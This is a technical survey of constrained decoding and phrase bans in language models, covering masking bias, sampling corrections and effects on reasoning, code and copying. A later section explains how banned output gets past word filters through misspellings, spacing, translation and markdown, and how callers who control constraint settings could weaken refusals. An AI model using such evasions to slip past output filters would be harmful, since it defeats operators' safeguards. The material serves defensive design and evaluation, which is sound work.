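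Loula and colleagues used ten particles on tasks with formal languages. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote database queries, 55.9% were correct with a mask alone and 59.7% with importance weights. Resampling didn't improve the queries, though it helped on the other three tasks. Adding checks too slow to run on every possible token, such as looking up whether a column belongs to a table, raised the share of correct queries to 62.0%. The gains from the weights were modest, and Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort these formats less than it distorts ordinary prose.

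Ten particles require about ten model evaluations per token of final output, although a server can run them as one batch. Streaming is also difficult, because the server can't show a word until every text that might still be chosen as the output has that word in the same position.

#### Combining both approaches

The fewer bad texts the first step proposes, the fewer particles sequential Monte Carlo needs. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, compare three ways of proposing the next token:

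- an ordinary mask, which allows a token if some permitted text of any length can follow;
- a mask that also requires the text to be able to finish within the length limit;
- a combination of the language model's probabilities with those of a hidden Markov model conditioned on the constraint.

The reweighting step then corrects for errors in the hidden Markov model, which Ctrl-G on its own can't do.

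They tested the methods with Llama 3.1 8B on function calls and database queries, and with GPT-2 on sentences with required words. None of the tasks was a phrase ban. For database queries, the share of correct answers was:

| Particles | Ordinary mask | Mask with length limit | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

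With a single particle, the hidden Markov model made the answers worse because the program had no other text to choose from. On function calls in JSON, the hidden Markov model reached 70.5% with four particles, while the ordinary mask reached 69.7% with sixteen.

Using fewer particles doesn't necessarily save time. The ordinary mask slowed generation by a factor of 1.08, and the mask with a length limit slowed it by a factor of 1.10. The hidden Markov model slowed it by a factor of 3.1 with 1,024 hidden states and 10.2 with 16,384. If time grows in proportion to the number of particles, four particles with the 16,384-state model take more than twice as long as sixteen with the ordinary mask.

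Dang and colleagues' mask with a length limit is useful for bans even without particles, because it takes the number of remaining tokens into account. Under a whole-word ban on "ion", for example, it would block any last token that leaves the text ending in those letters.

### A test with a list of bad words

*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* directly compares methods on a ban. Its own method, Gen-C, first lets the model write a text without the ban. It then computes how likely each possible token is at each position, given the rest of that text, and treats the positions as independent. This simplification lets Gen-C apply the ban exactly and draw permitted texts close to the original. Gen-C then uses importance weights based on the real model to select which of these texts to return.

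The experiment used Llama 3 8B, prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and continuations of at most 20 tokens. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the toxicity. The percentages show how often at least one of several continuations of a prompt was toxic:

| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 14.3% | 38.3% | 14.45 |
| Masking | 12.5% | 32.4% | 14.50 |
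| Gen-C | 11.0% | 28.0% | 14.50 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so the two methods reduced fluency by the same small amount. Both blocked the same words, but on toxic prompts Gen-C reduced toxicity by 10.3 percentage points and masking by 5.9. This fits the theory, because a mask changes only the end of a sentence that was leading to a slur, while the weights favor sentences less likely to contain one. The continuations were very short, so the test is weak evidence about whole replies.

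### Properties that no pattern describes

Toxicity has no list of forbidden strings, so a program has to learn the weight from examples. An ordinary classifier judges finished texts, so exact lookahead would mean running it on every possible continuation. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) avoids this by training a simple classifier that scores individual tokens and combining it with a hidden Markov model to compute the expected score of the whole continuation. It then multiplies the language model's probability for each token by that score. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) reports a toxicity rate of 0.25% for its own learned guidance, compared with 37.25% for ordinary sampling and 2.75% for picking the best of several finished texts. The same method raised the rate to 93.75% when the researchers reversed the goal. Learned weights can make toxic text rare, but they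 are a soft ban because a classifier can miss cases.

A learned weight may not be worth training when a programmer can write a rule instead. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on replies that had to contain certain English constructions. Classifiers trained to predict from an unfinished sentence whether the construction would appear achieved 69.1% accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B. Short programs that checked the text, combined with sequential Monte Carlo, achieved 71.6% with 8 particles and 78.1% with 32. But the replies guided by classifiers had richer content, scoring 4.27 against about 3.05.

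### Training costs, errors and very restrictive bans

Each hidden Markov model approximates one language model, so an operator who changes language models has to train a new hidden Markov model. Dang and colleagues needed about two hours on an H100 graphics card to generate 2 million training texts, then between 0.2 and 3 hours to train the hidden Markov model. Once trained, it works for any ban list. The operator also needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which most hosted services don't provide.

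If the helper underestimates the chance of a violation, the output moves back toward ordinary masking, and if it overestimates the chance, it suppresses harmless sentences. Both errors are hard to notice because every output still obeys the ban. Dang and colleagues found that a small helper did nearly as well as a large one on function calls once there were 16 particles (71.5% against 71.6%), so the other texts can make up for a rough estimate.

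Very restrictive bans are harder because the helper learns from ordinary text, which contains almost no sentences that satisfy, for example, a ban on the letter "e". McCurdy and colleagues tested an extreme ban without such a helper, allowing only about 3,400 word forms that beginners know. With four particles and no vocabulary limit, Qwen 2 with half a billion parameters produced the required grammar 95% of the time. The limit reduced this to 85%, and using eight particles raised it to 94%. More particles also improved the quality of the replies, especially under the vocabulary limit. But with 32 particles, Llama 3.1 8B wrote only 60 words per minute, slower than the 70 to 90 that language learners read.

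## Effects on answers, reasoning and code

The corrections for skew are all meant to reproduce the target distribution, but sampling from that distribution doesn't guarantee good answers. If a ban removes the texts in which a model reasons best, even an exact sampler will make more mistakes. Only a few experiments have measured this effect for bans. Far more evidence exists for required formats such as JSON. Masks enforce these formats too, but usually remove much more probability than bans do, so the results only partly apply to bans.

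### Hesitation words in reasoning models

Reasoning models often interrupt their reasoning with "Wait" or "Hmm" and check a step again, sometimes long after they have reached the right answer. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned such words to shorten the reasoning. They ran QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, 32 times on a set of competition problems and picked out frequent words from its output. The published list has 17 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "check" and "any".

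The software then gave a large negative logit to every token that contained one of these words. The researchers removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". Anyone who copies the method has to do the same, because the rule also matches "know" and "many".

They tested the ban on AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions for school students. Each cell shows accuracy without and with the ban, then the reduction in length:

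| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5%; 30% | 73.3% → 71.3%; 16% | 66.7% → 68.0%; 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0%; 28% | 70.0% → 69.3%; 26% | 59.3% → 62.7%; 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7%; 13% | 81.3% → 83.3%; 16% | 66.7% → 64.4%; 14% |

The replies clearly became shorter, but the accuracy figures are too noisy to show a gain or a loss. Each AIME has 30 problems, each attempted five times, so a difference of two percentage points is only three answers out of 150. The scoring also favors any method that shortens replies, because a reply that reached 32,768 tokens before finishing counted as wrong.

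The ban did more harm on other tasks. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, wrote 40% to 60% less and lost accuracy on all four image tests, with the largest drop being 7.3 points.

Banning these words also hurt *distilled* models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. The three models in the table were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. When Wang and colleagues banned the same words in distilled Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025.

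How a model learned the word "wait" may explain the difference. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 models that were trained with reinforcement learning without first learning to write "wait". Their accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of them still almost never used the word. By contrast, 13 of 14 models trained on written reasoning started using it. A model can therefore learn to reason well without "wait", but one that learned from texts full of it may depend on it.

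Milder interventions seem to be safer for distilled models. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a soft ban on eight such expressions shortened the replies of a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters by about 1,000 tokens each, with little loss of accuracy. Part of the reduction may come from preventing repetition, since inserting a single "wait" made further ones up to 100 times as likely.

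*Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (2025) suppresses reflection words according to how certain the model is of its answer. With a distilled 7B model, this shortened AIME 2024 replies by 28.7% without reducing accuracy. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) instead proposes leaving the words in place and using them as a cue to check whether the model has already done enough work to answer.

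A list of banned words taken from one model may not suit another. Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens but began sentences with "perhaps" 28 times. Wang and colleagues' list doesn't include "perhaps".

### Banning ordinary words

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a longer list of hesitation words in two distilled models by blocking the last token of each listed sequence, as vLLM's `bad_words` option does. As controls, they banned a similar number of random words, such as "near", "large" and "total", and then words that the model used about as often as the hesitation words. These controls provide the most useful numbers for an operator who wants to ban everyday vocabulary.

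| Model and banned words | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| 7B, hesitation words | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| 7B, random words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |
| 7B, equally frequent words | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |
| 1.5B, none | 28.0% | 7.7% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| 1.5B, hesitation words | 28.5% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 75.6% |
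| 1.5B, random words | 25.7% | 8.8% | 7.3% | 74.6% |
| 1.5B, equally frequent words | 27.5% | 8.2% | 10.0% | 74.4% |

The first two tests cover general reasoning and academic subjects, and GSM8K consists of school word problems. Banning a few dozen ordinary words lowered the 7B model's scores by at most about three points. Its BIG-Bench Hard score rose slightly with the ban, even though the list of frequent words included "that", "which" and "when". The smaller model was worse at finding other wordings, and its AIME score fell by half when the researchers banned random words.

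Very different length limits may explain why the gains from banning hesitation words seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' results for distilled models. Yu and colleagues stopped every reply at 4,096 tokens, while Wang and colleagues' models averaged more than 12,000 tokens per reply on AIME 2024. The lower limit probably cut off many replies, so a ban that shortened the reasoning could raise the score just by letting more replies finish.

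### *The Great Gatsby* without chosen letters

*Gatsby without the 'E'* (Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the language a ban can remove before the text suffers. It used Llama 3 8B to rewrite *The Great Gatsby* while banning every token that contained a chosen letter. The software compared 20 candidates at a time with beam search, produced ten versions of each paragraph and kept the one closest in meaning to the original. The study repeated this on the first 200 paragraphs for each letter of the alphabet and for several groups of letters.

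Banning any of the 16 rarest letters, up to "u" at 3.6% of the text, changed the meaning little and left fewer than two grammar mistakes per paragraph. With more common letters, mistakes rose sharply and similarity to the original fell steadily. When the banned letters made up more than about 40% of normal text, the output had little to do with the novel, and when all five vowels were banned, the model produced rows of brackets.

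These results are less precise than they look, for several reasons:

- The sample paragraph for "u" is the original, unchanged, with "you" and "just" still in it. The ban evidently failed there, so the limit of 3.6% is uncertain.
- The similarity score doesn't separate good texts from bad ones very well. The version without "e" scored 0.71, but simply deleting every "e" from the novel scored 0.61.
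- The researchers corrected the texts with the same grammar checker that they used to count mistakes. Without this and other cleaning, the mistake score for the "e" ban rose from 0.88 to 2.37.
- They had trained the model on pairs of paraphrases. Without that training, similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.30 and the mistake score rose to 26.

The last point matters most for a ban on an ordinary model, because the mask alone produced very poor text. However, a letter ban is much more severe than a phrase ban. The letter "e" makes up about 12% of English text and appears in more than 37% of the novel's words, whereas a list of stock phrases affects only a small fraction of what a model writes.

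### Banning tool calls while the tools stay in the prompt

A ban can also conflict with the prompt. For example, an operator of NVIDIA's Dynamo can ban the markers that open a tool call but leave the tool descriptions in place. The prompt then describes tools that the model can't call, which may make its replies worse. By default, Dynamo removes the descriptions when an application sets `tool_choice` to "none".

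NVIDIA says the default usually gives cleaner replies, but it provides no measurements and notes that the size of the effect depends on the model and the workload. The ban works only in Dynamo's Rust processing path. Without the ban, text that looks like a tool call can appear in the reply, though the server doesn't treat it as one.

A prompt conflicts with the mask when it encourages phrases the mask forbids, for example by including sample replies that use them. Changing the prompt first leaves the mask with fewer phrases to block.

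### The dispute over required formats

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models gave worse answers when they had to reason inside a strict format such as JSON. Researchers still disagree about whether masking tokens causes the decline.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, blame the mask. They measure its effect by the remaining mass $r_i$ at each step. If a model would normally begin with "The answer is" but has to begin with a brace, the remaining mass at that step is close to zero. Adding up $\ln(1/r_i)$ over a text and averaging over the masked outputs gives what they call the *projection tax*. From the formulas for masking and the target distribution, it follows that

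$$\text{projection tax} = \text{distortion} + \ln\frac{1}{Z}$$

where the distortion is the KL divergence from the target and $Z$ is the total probability of all permitted texts. In the two-letter example with AA banned, the tax is 0.347, of which 0.059 is distortion. Even an exact sampler would have the other 0.288, so a large tax doesn't prove that masking has skewed the output. It does show that the model is continuing from text it would seldom have written, and Reddy and colleagues argue that this spoils the answer.

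In one example, a model has to solve $3(2x - 1) = 81$ and output only a JSON field with the answer. It answers 27, which is the value of $2x - 1$. When it first writes a draft without a mask and then fills in the field with the draft in view, it correctly answers 14. This two-step method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

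To separate the effect of the mask from that of the instructions, they compared three conditions on MATH500, a set of harder problems:

| Model size | Plain prompt | Prompt describes the format | Format prompt and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |

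Describing the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. But if the format had room only for the answer, as in the algebra example, the mask also stopped the model from writing out its reasoning first, which a model without a mask can do by ignoring the format. The drops in the table may therefore be due more to the loss of written reasoning than to masking itself.

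Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?*, reach the opposite conclusion by keeping the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning the same with and without a mask. Their argument depends on two conditions:

1. If the constraint allows the correct answer, masking can't make that answer less likely, because it never lowers the probability of a permitted text.
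2. If the mask also removes some probability along the way to the correct answer, that answer becomes more likely.

They tested ten models on tasks that included joining the last letters of four names. In one arrangement, the model reasoned inside a JSON field. In the other, it reasoned freely and then gave a JSON answer. The mask enforced the format and required the answer to have exactly four letters:

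| Model | JSON reasoning, no mask | JSON reasoning, mask | Free reasoning, no mask | Free reasoning, mask on answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 9.8% | 54.2% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

The mask improved every score in the table. One model correctly found the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya", which the four-letter rule changed to "oyaa". Some gains on other tasks reflect strict scoring instead. Gemma 2 9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K because the scoring program could read only 0.2% of the JSON replies it wrote without the mask. The scoring rules rejected even correct JSON if it was inside a Markdown code block.

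The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both got good results by letting the model reason freely and applying the token mask only to the final answer. Reasoning inside JSON severely lowered some small models' scores but lowered Qwen3.5-27B's by only a few points.

The proof doesn't cover a ban that applies to the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues say such a ban can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which lines of reasoning it removes. An operator who only wants to keep a phrase out of the visible reply can avoid the problem by leaving the reasoning unrestricted. Dynamo, for example, can let the server switch on the grammar only after the reasoning ends.

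A small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is closer to a ban. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, for example from 94.6% to 85.8% for Qwen3.5-4B. This is a much more severe restriction than banning an occasional phrase, because the prompt still specified the blocked labels and almost all the probability was on words the model couldn't use.

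### Code and configuration files

Nguyen and colleagues' first condition often fails in code, because the program that checks the code may reject valid solutions. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested a mask meant to prevent type errors in TypeScript. The mask didn't support some legal features, such as calling a function before defining it. Across six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, masking lowered the share of working programs in nearly every setting. For Qwen 2.5 32B on one set of problems, the share fell from 82.3% to 72.3%.

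In one problem, the model started to write a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would define further down. The mask blocked the name after "is", so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that checks for something else. The program compiled but didn't work. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without a mask.

Training can reduce the conflict. After Biagiola and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 32B with rewards for writing programs the checker accepted, its score with the mask rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it scored without the mask.

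They then turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, where they could write a complete grammar. From it they removed one feature at a time, which amounts to adding a ban. The table shows the share of outputs that matched the reference exactly:

| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
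| grammar, no comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| grammar, no optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| grammar, no space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

Banning comments did no harm, but banning a single optional space ruined the largest model's results. This is probably because a model rarely writes comments in such a file but normally puts a space before "=" on every line, so the mask repeatedly removes the token it would normally write. It therefore helps to count how often a model uses a short string in ordinary output before banning it.

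The last row shows that a larger model isn't necessarily safer. All the models in these experiments are open-weight and have at most 80 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in the largest hosted models.

### Signs of damage

Repetition is the easiest sign to measure. Under the TypeScript mask, some models repeated a token or sequence until they ran out of time or tokens. This happened in about 6% of Gemma 2 2B's programs on one test at low temperature, compared with 0.1% without a mask. Under the ban on a space before "=", about 97% of the 80B model's outputs reached a limit. A rise in the share of replies that hit the length limit is therefore an early warning.

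A spelling check detects broken words, such as the "unches" that appeared when Melcer and colleagues banned the letter "i". Balasubramanian and colleagues' dictionaries did not recognize 35.6% of the words in the original *Gatsby*, mostly names and old-fashioned terms, so a high count of unrecognized words is weak evidence by itself and needs to be compared with the count in output from the same prompts without the ban.

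Abrupt changes of subject are harder for software to detect. In the original, the narrator comes back from the East and recalls advice from his father. The version without "e" is also grammatical, but in it he comes back to India and gives the advice to his father.

Answers like 27 and calls like `isNaN` also look normal, so they can be caught only on tasks with known answers or working tests. Probabilities can help choose which replies to inspect. Biagiola and colleagues computed each program's probability under the model without a mask. The masked programs that ran out of time were extremely unlikely. On problems that Gemma 2 2B solved both with and without the mask, the masked and unmasked programs were about equally likely.

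## How banned content returns in another form and how to test for it

Even when a ban doesn't damage the answers, the banned content may come back in a form that the list doesn't cover. A correct hard ban guarantees only that the exact pattern never appears. A ban on "banana" blocks every way of splitting the word into tokens, but not "bananna", the Spanish "plátano" or "the long yellow fruit". The guarantee also covers only the text that the finite-state machine reads, which may differ from the text on the screen. If the model writes `ban**ana**`, the machine finds no match because the asterisks for bold type interrupt the word, but the reader sees "banana".

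Banned content can return in three ways:

- The model drifts to a near variant by itself. The ban removes the most likely wording, and the next most likely may be almost the same.
- A user makes an ordinary request that changes the form, for example for a translation or for text in capitals.
- Someone deliberately looks for a form that the list doesn't cover.

Better matching can stop much of the drift. It does less about ordinary requests and gives little protection against deliberate attempts.

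### Near-copies of banned text

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues banned models from copying their training data. The method, memorization-free decoding (MemFree), checks each token before adding it to the text and picks another if the token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data.

The training data was the Pile, about 800 GB of text, which is too much to search at every step. Ippolito and colleagues therefore stored the ten-token runs in a *Bloom filter*, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, the software uses each of several hash functions to compute a position in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, it computes the positions again and checks the bits. If any bit is 0, the run isn't in the filter. If all are 1, the run is probably there,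 but other runs may have set the same bits. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored run, but it sometimes reports a run that wasn't stored.

For $N$ runs and a false alarm rate of $f$, the filter needs

$$m = \frac{-N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. At a rate of 1%, that is about 9.6 bits per run, however long the runs are. Storing every run in the Pile would have taken 40.5 GB. Ippolito and colleagues kept only those that occurred at least ten times, since models memorize repeated text most often, and this reduced the filter to 1.6 GB. One processor core could check 10,000 runs in about 50 milliseconds.

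At this rate, false alarms block about five harmless tokens in a 500-token reply. Correct matches can do more damage when ten tokens cover only a little text. The name "Academia de Bellas Artes de San Fernando" was long enough to trigger the filter. The tokenizer split Russian into very small pieces, so 99.6% of the reference texts in one Russian test contained a blocked run.

The ban on exact copies cut the number of test passages that a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to four, all of which were too rare in the Pile to be in the filter. The ban also made the output less similar to the training data overall, but many near-copies remained. Most 50-token continuations needed fewer than five changes to pass the filter. The models misspelled a word, changed the spacing or punctuation, or wrote "&" for "and". A text that changes only every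 tenth token of the original matches it at 90% of positions without containing a banned run.

Near-copies can be as likely as the exact text even before a ban. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model a passage from *The Great Gatsby* to continue. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%, and two near-copies had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. If a ban removed only the exact text and rescaled everything else equally, the combined probability of the two near-copies would rise from 21.5% to 25.1%. A mask can raise it further, because masking favors texts that follow the banned passage almost to its end. For some other passages, the exact text had a probability of zero and the near-copies totaled more than 85%, so banning the exact text would have changed nothing.

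The same problem arises when the protected text is in the prompt. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 with news articles as background and MemFree to block copying. Copied text again got past the filter with misspellings and extra spaces. The ban also removed some facts, which copyright doesn't protect. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on questions about the banned articles fell from 53.9 to 47.3 out of 100, while its score on similar articles outside the ban fell only from 55.8 to 53.9.

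### Other forms of the same word

In languages with many word endings, a model can avoid a banned form of a word by using another form of the same word. Jon and colleagues measured this in English-to-Czech translation. They translated each sentence once, banned the words in the output that didn't occur in a human translation, and translated the sentence again. They then counted how many banned words came back in exactly the same form, and how many came back in any form with the same *lemma*, or dictionary form.

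The method was not a mask. The model received the forbidden words along with the English sentence and had learned in training to avoid them. Jon and colleagues trained one model with the exact forms and another with stems:

| Forbidden words given as | Returned in the listed form | Returned in any form | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact forms | 9% | 34% | 38.5 |
| stems | 22% | 39% | 36.9 |

After training on exact forms, 25% of the forbidden words came back only in a different form. In one sentence, four of eight forbidden words returned with new endings and a fifth in a variant spelling. Training on stems lowered this share to 17%, but mainly because more words returned in their original form. The share that returned in any form rose, and the translations got worse. The lemma figures are slightly imprecise because the program that finds lemmas recognized only 96% of the words even without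 a ban.

Jon and colleagues also tested a filter that discarded candidate translations containing a forbidden token sequence. At its strictest setting, 5% of the forbidden words still appeared in a case-insensitive count. Most of these were probably capitalized or tokenized differently.

### The same meaning in new words

A model can also keep the content of a banned text without any of its phrases. *CopyBench* (2024) tested whether models copy passages from novels, and whether they reuse the plot and characters when asked for an original story. For Llama 3 70B, MemFree had these effects:

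| Share of outputs with | No ban | MemFree |
|---|---|---|
| a nearly exact copy of the next 50 words | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| more than five of the book's main events | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| more than three of its characters | 15.6% | 15.5% |

The ban removed nearly all the literal copying but left the borrowed plots and characters as they were. That is enough for someone who wants to stop long quotations, but it does almost nothing for a publisher who objects to imitations of a novel.

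Word bans also miss some toxic language, because a model can express contempt or make threats without using a listed word. For example, the bad-word mask on Llama 3 8B left most of the toxicity in place.

A larger audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, examined sentences from the web with four filters that developers use to clean training data, two of them word lists and two classifiers. All four filters passed 257,210 of the sentences. MD-Judge, a language model trained to detect unsafe text, put 2,948 of these, about 1.1%, in its category for toxic or demeaning content. This percentage measures how often MD-Judge disagreed with the filters, not how many of the sentences were harmful, because MD-Judge also makes mistakes. Two people read a sample and would have kept 91.3% of the text in it that MD-Judge and two similar models flagged.

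### Lists that block harmless text about minorities

Word lists also match text that shouldn't be removed. One list in the audit consists of sexual vocabulary, and Google used it to clean the training data for its T5 model. Stranisci and colleagues found that, among sentences flagged by at least one filter, this list matched 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people.

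The audit's two readers, both students, would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, including a sentence about a drag queen character apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. They read 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the web as a whole.

The bias depends on the list. The audit's other list focuses on racist and misogynist slurs and contains no terms for transgender people, so it matched a smaller share of the flagged sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%).

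An earlier study, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), applied the list of sexual vocabulary to sentences that named people. The list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonized countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of the mentions of men. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that the same kind of block list removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language, a group of English dialects.

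All of this evidence comes from filters on training data. If the same list were used as a ban during sampling, it would match the same strings, but the model would write something else where the filter would have removed the whole sentence. A reply about a transgender person might use clumsier wording or move to another subject. Before using a public word list, an operator should therefore run it over harmless text about the groups it's likely to affect and delete the entries that match.

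### Ordinary requests and deliberate attempts

A user can get around a ban unintentionally by asking for a passage in another layout, or for code with variable names in another language, because the output no longer matches the original string. Ippolito and colleagues tested such changes with 42 open-source software licenses, long texts that models often memorize. The newer of two GPT-3 versions produced recognizable copies of 30 licenses in their normal form. When the form changed, it still produced copies of 13 to 25 in the new form, depending on the change. An exact filter built from the originals would have missed these altered copies.

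They found the same weakness in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Even with ordinary prompts, the 2022 version produced near-copies of public code that passed the filter because they had different capitals or spacing and small errors.

A determined user can keep asking for banned content in different forms until one gets past the ban. Ippolito and colleagues argue that no defense can anticipate every style, and that the task gets harder as models get better at changing the form of a text. A phrase ban is therefore a poor way to stop a model from revealing a secret. Untrusted callers who can change the constraint settings may also be able to weaken the model's refusals, so the operator should control those settings.

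### Matching more than the exact string

The cheapest improvement is to normalize the text before the machine reads it, so that variants of a character count as the same one. Converting capitals to lower case is the simplest case. Other useful steps are:

1. Apply the Unicode standard's NFKC normalization, which turns full-width letters and joined characters such as "ﬁ" into ordinary letters.
2. Replace lookalike letters from other alphabets. NFKC leaves a Cyrillic "а" as it is, so this step needs a separate table. It would have caught the Cyrillic letters in the missing-vowel experiment.
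3. Delete invisible characters and formatting marks.
4. Reduce each run of spaces, tabs and line breaks to one space.

The finite-state machine can catch a banned phrase whose characters or spacing have been changed without running another search. It makes the same transition for every variant of a letter, and stays in its current state when it reads an invisible character or a repeated space.

Each step can also create new false matches. A machine that ignored spaces altogether would find "nab" in "an abbot". Tolerating misspellings is riskier, because a ban on "nab" that allowed one wrong letter would also block "nap", "lab" and "tab". It works better for long phrases, because few harmless strings are within two edits (inserted, deleted or replaced characters) of "voice barely above a whisper". A nondeterministic machine for a phrase of $n$ characters and up to $k$ edits needs $(n+1)(k+1)$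 states, or 87 for this phrase with two edits. But the machine would still allow "voice barely above a murmur", which is more than two edits away.

The operator can block a word's other endings by masking its stem, such as "delv" for "delve" and "delving". Irregular forms such as "mice" for "mouse" need their own entries. Jon and colleagues got poor results with stems in Czech, but they only gave the stems to the model as input and did not enforce them, so those results are not evidence against masking.

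### Limiting copying without a list

*Anchored Decoding*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, needs no list of protected text. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine a strong model, which may have memorized protected books, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the software mixes their probabilities:

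$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{safe}}(v)^{w}\; p_{\text{strong}}(v)^{1-w}$$

The method chooses the smallest weight $w$ that keeps the KL divergence of the mixture from the safe model within a budget. When the two models assign similar probabilities to the next word, $w$ is 0 and only the strong model is used. In a memorized passage, their probabilities differ sharply because the strong model gives a probability close to 1 to a next word that is unlikely under the safe model.

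Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the strong model gives the memorized one 99% while the safe model gives it 5%. With $w = 1/2$, the mixture gives it

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.05}}{\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.05} + \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.95}} \approx 0.70$$

This would use about 1.5 nats of the budget. A single token at 70% is still likely, but the chance of copying 50 such tokens in a row would fall from about 60% to roughly one in 77 million.

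The software carries any budget that a step doesn't use over to later steps. It starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorized, because He and colleagues found that most copying begins early in the reply.

They tested the method on 16 novels still under copyright, using Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model and a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much more the strong model copied than the safe one, and looked for settings that removed at least 75% of the difference. The best results under that condition were:

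| Method | Claims supported by web sources | Fluency (1–5) | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemFree | 37% | 3.18 | 1.0× |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.02 | 1.1× |

Anchored Decoding reached the 75% mark with all six pairs of models, while MemFree reached it with only one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MemFree, whose block list for each prompt came from a single retrieved passage.

The method also has a mathematical guarantee. The budgets for all steps add up to a total, $K$, and the divergence of the whole text from the safe model can't exceed it. If the safe model would begin a reply with a certain passage with probability $q$, it follows that the combined system does so with a probability of at most

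$$\frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}$$

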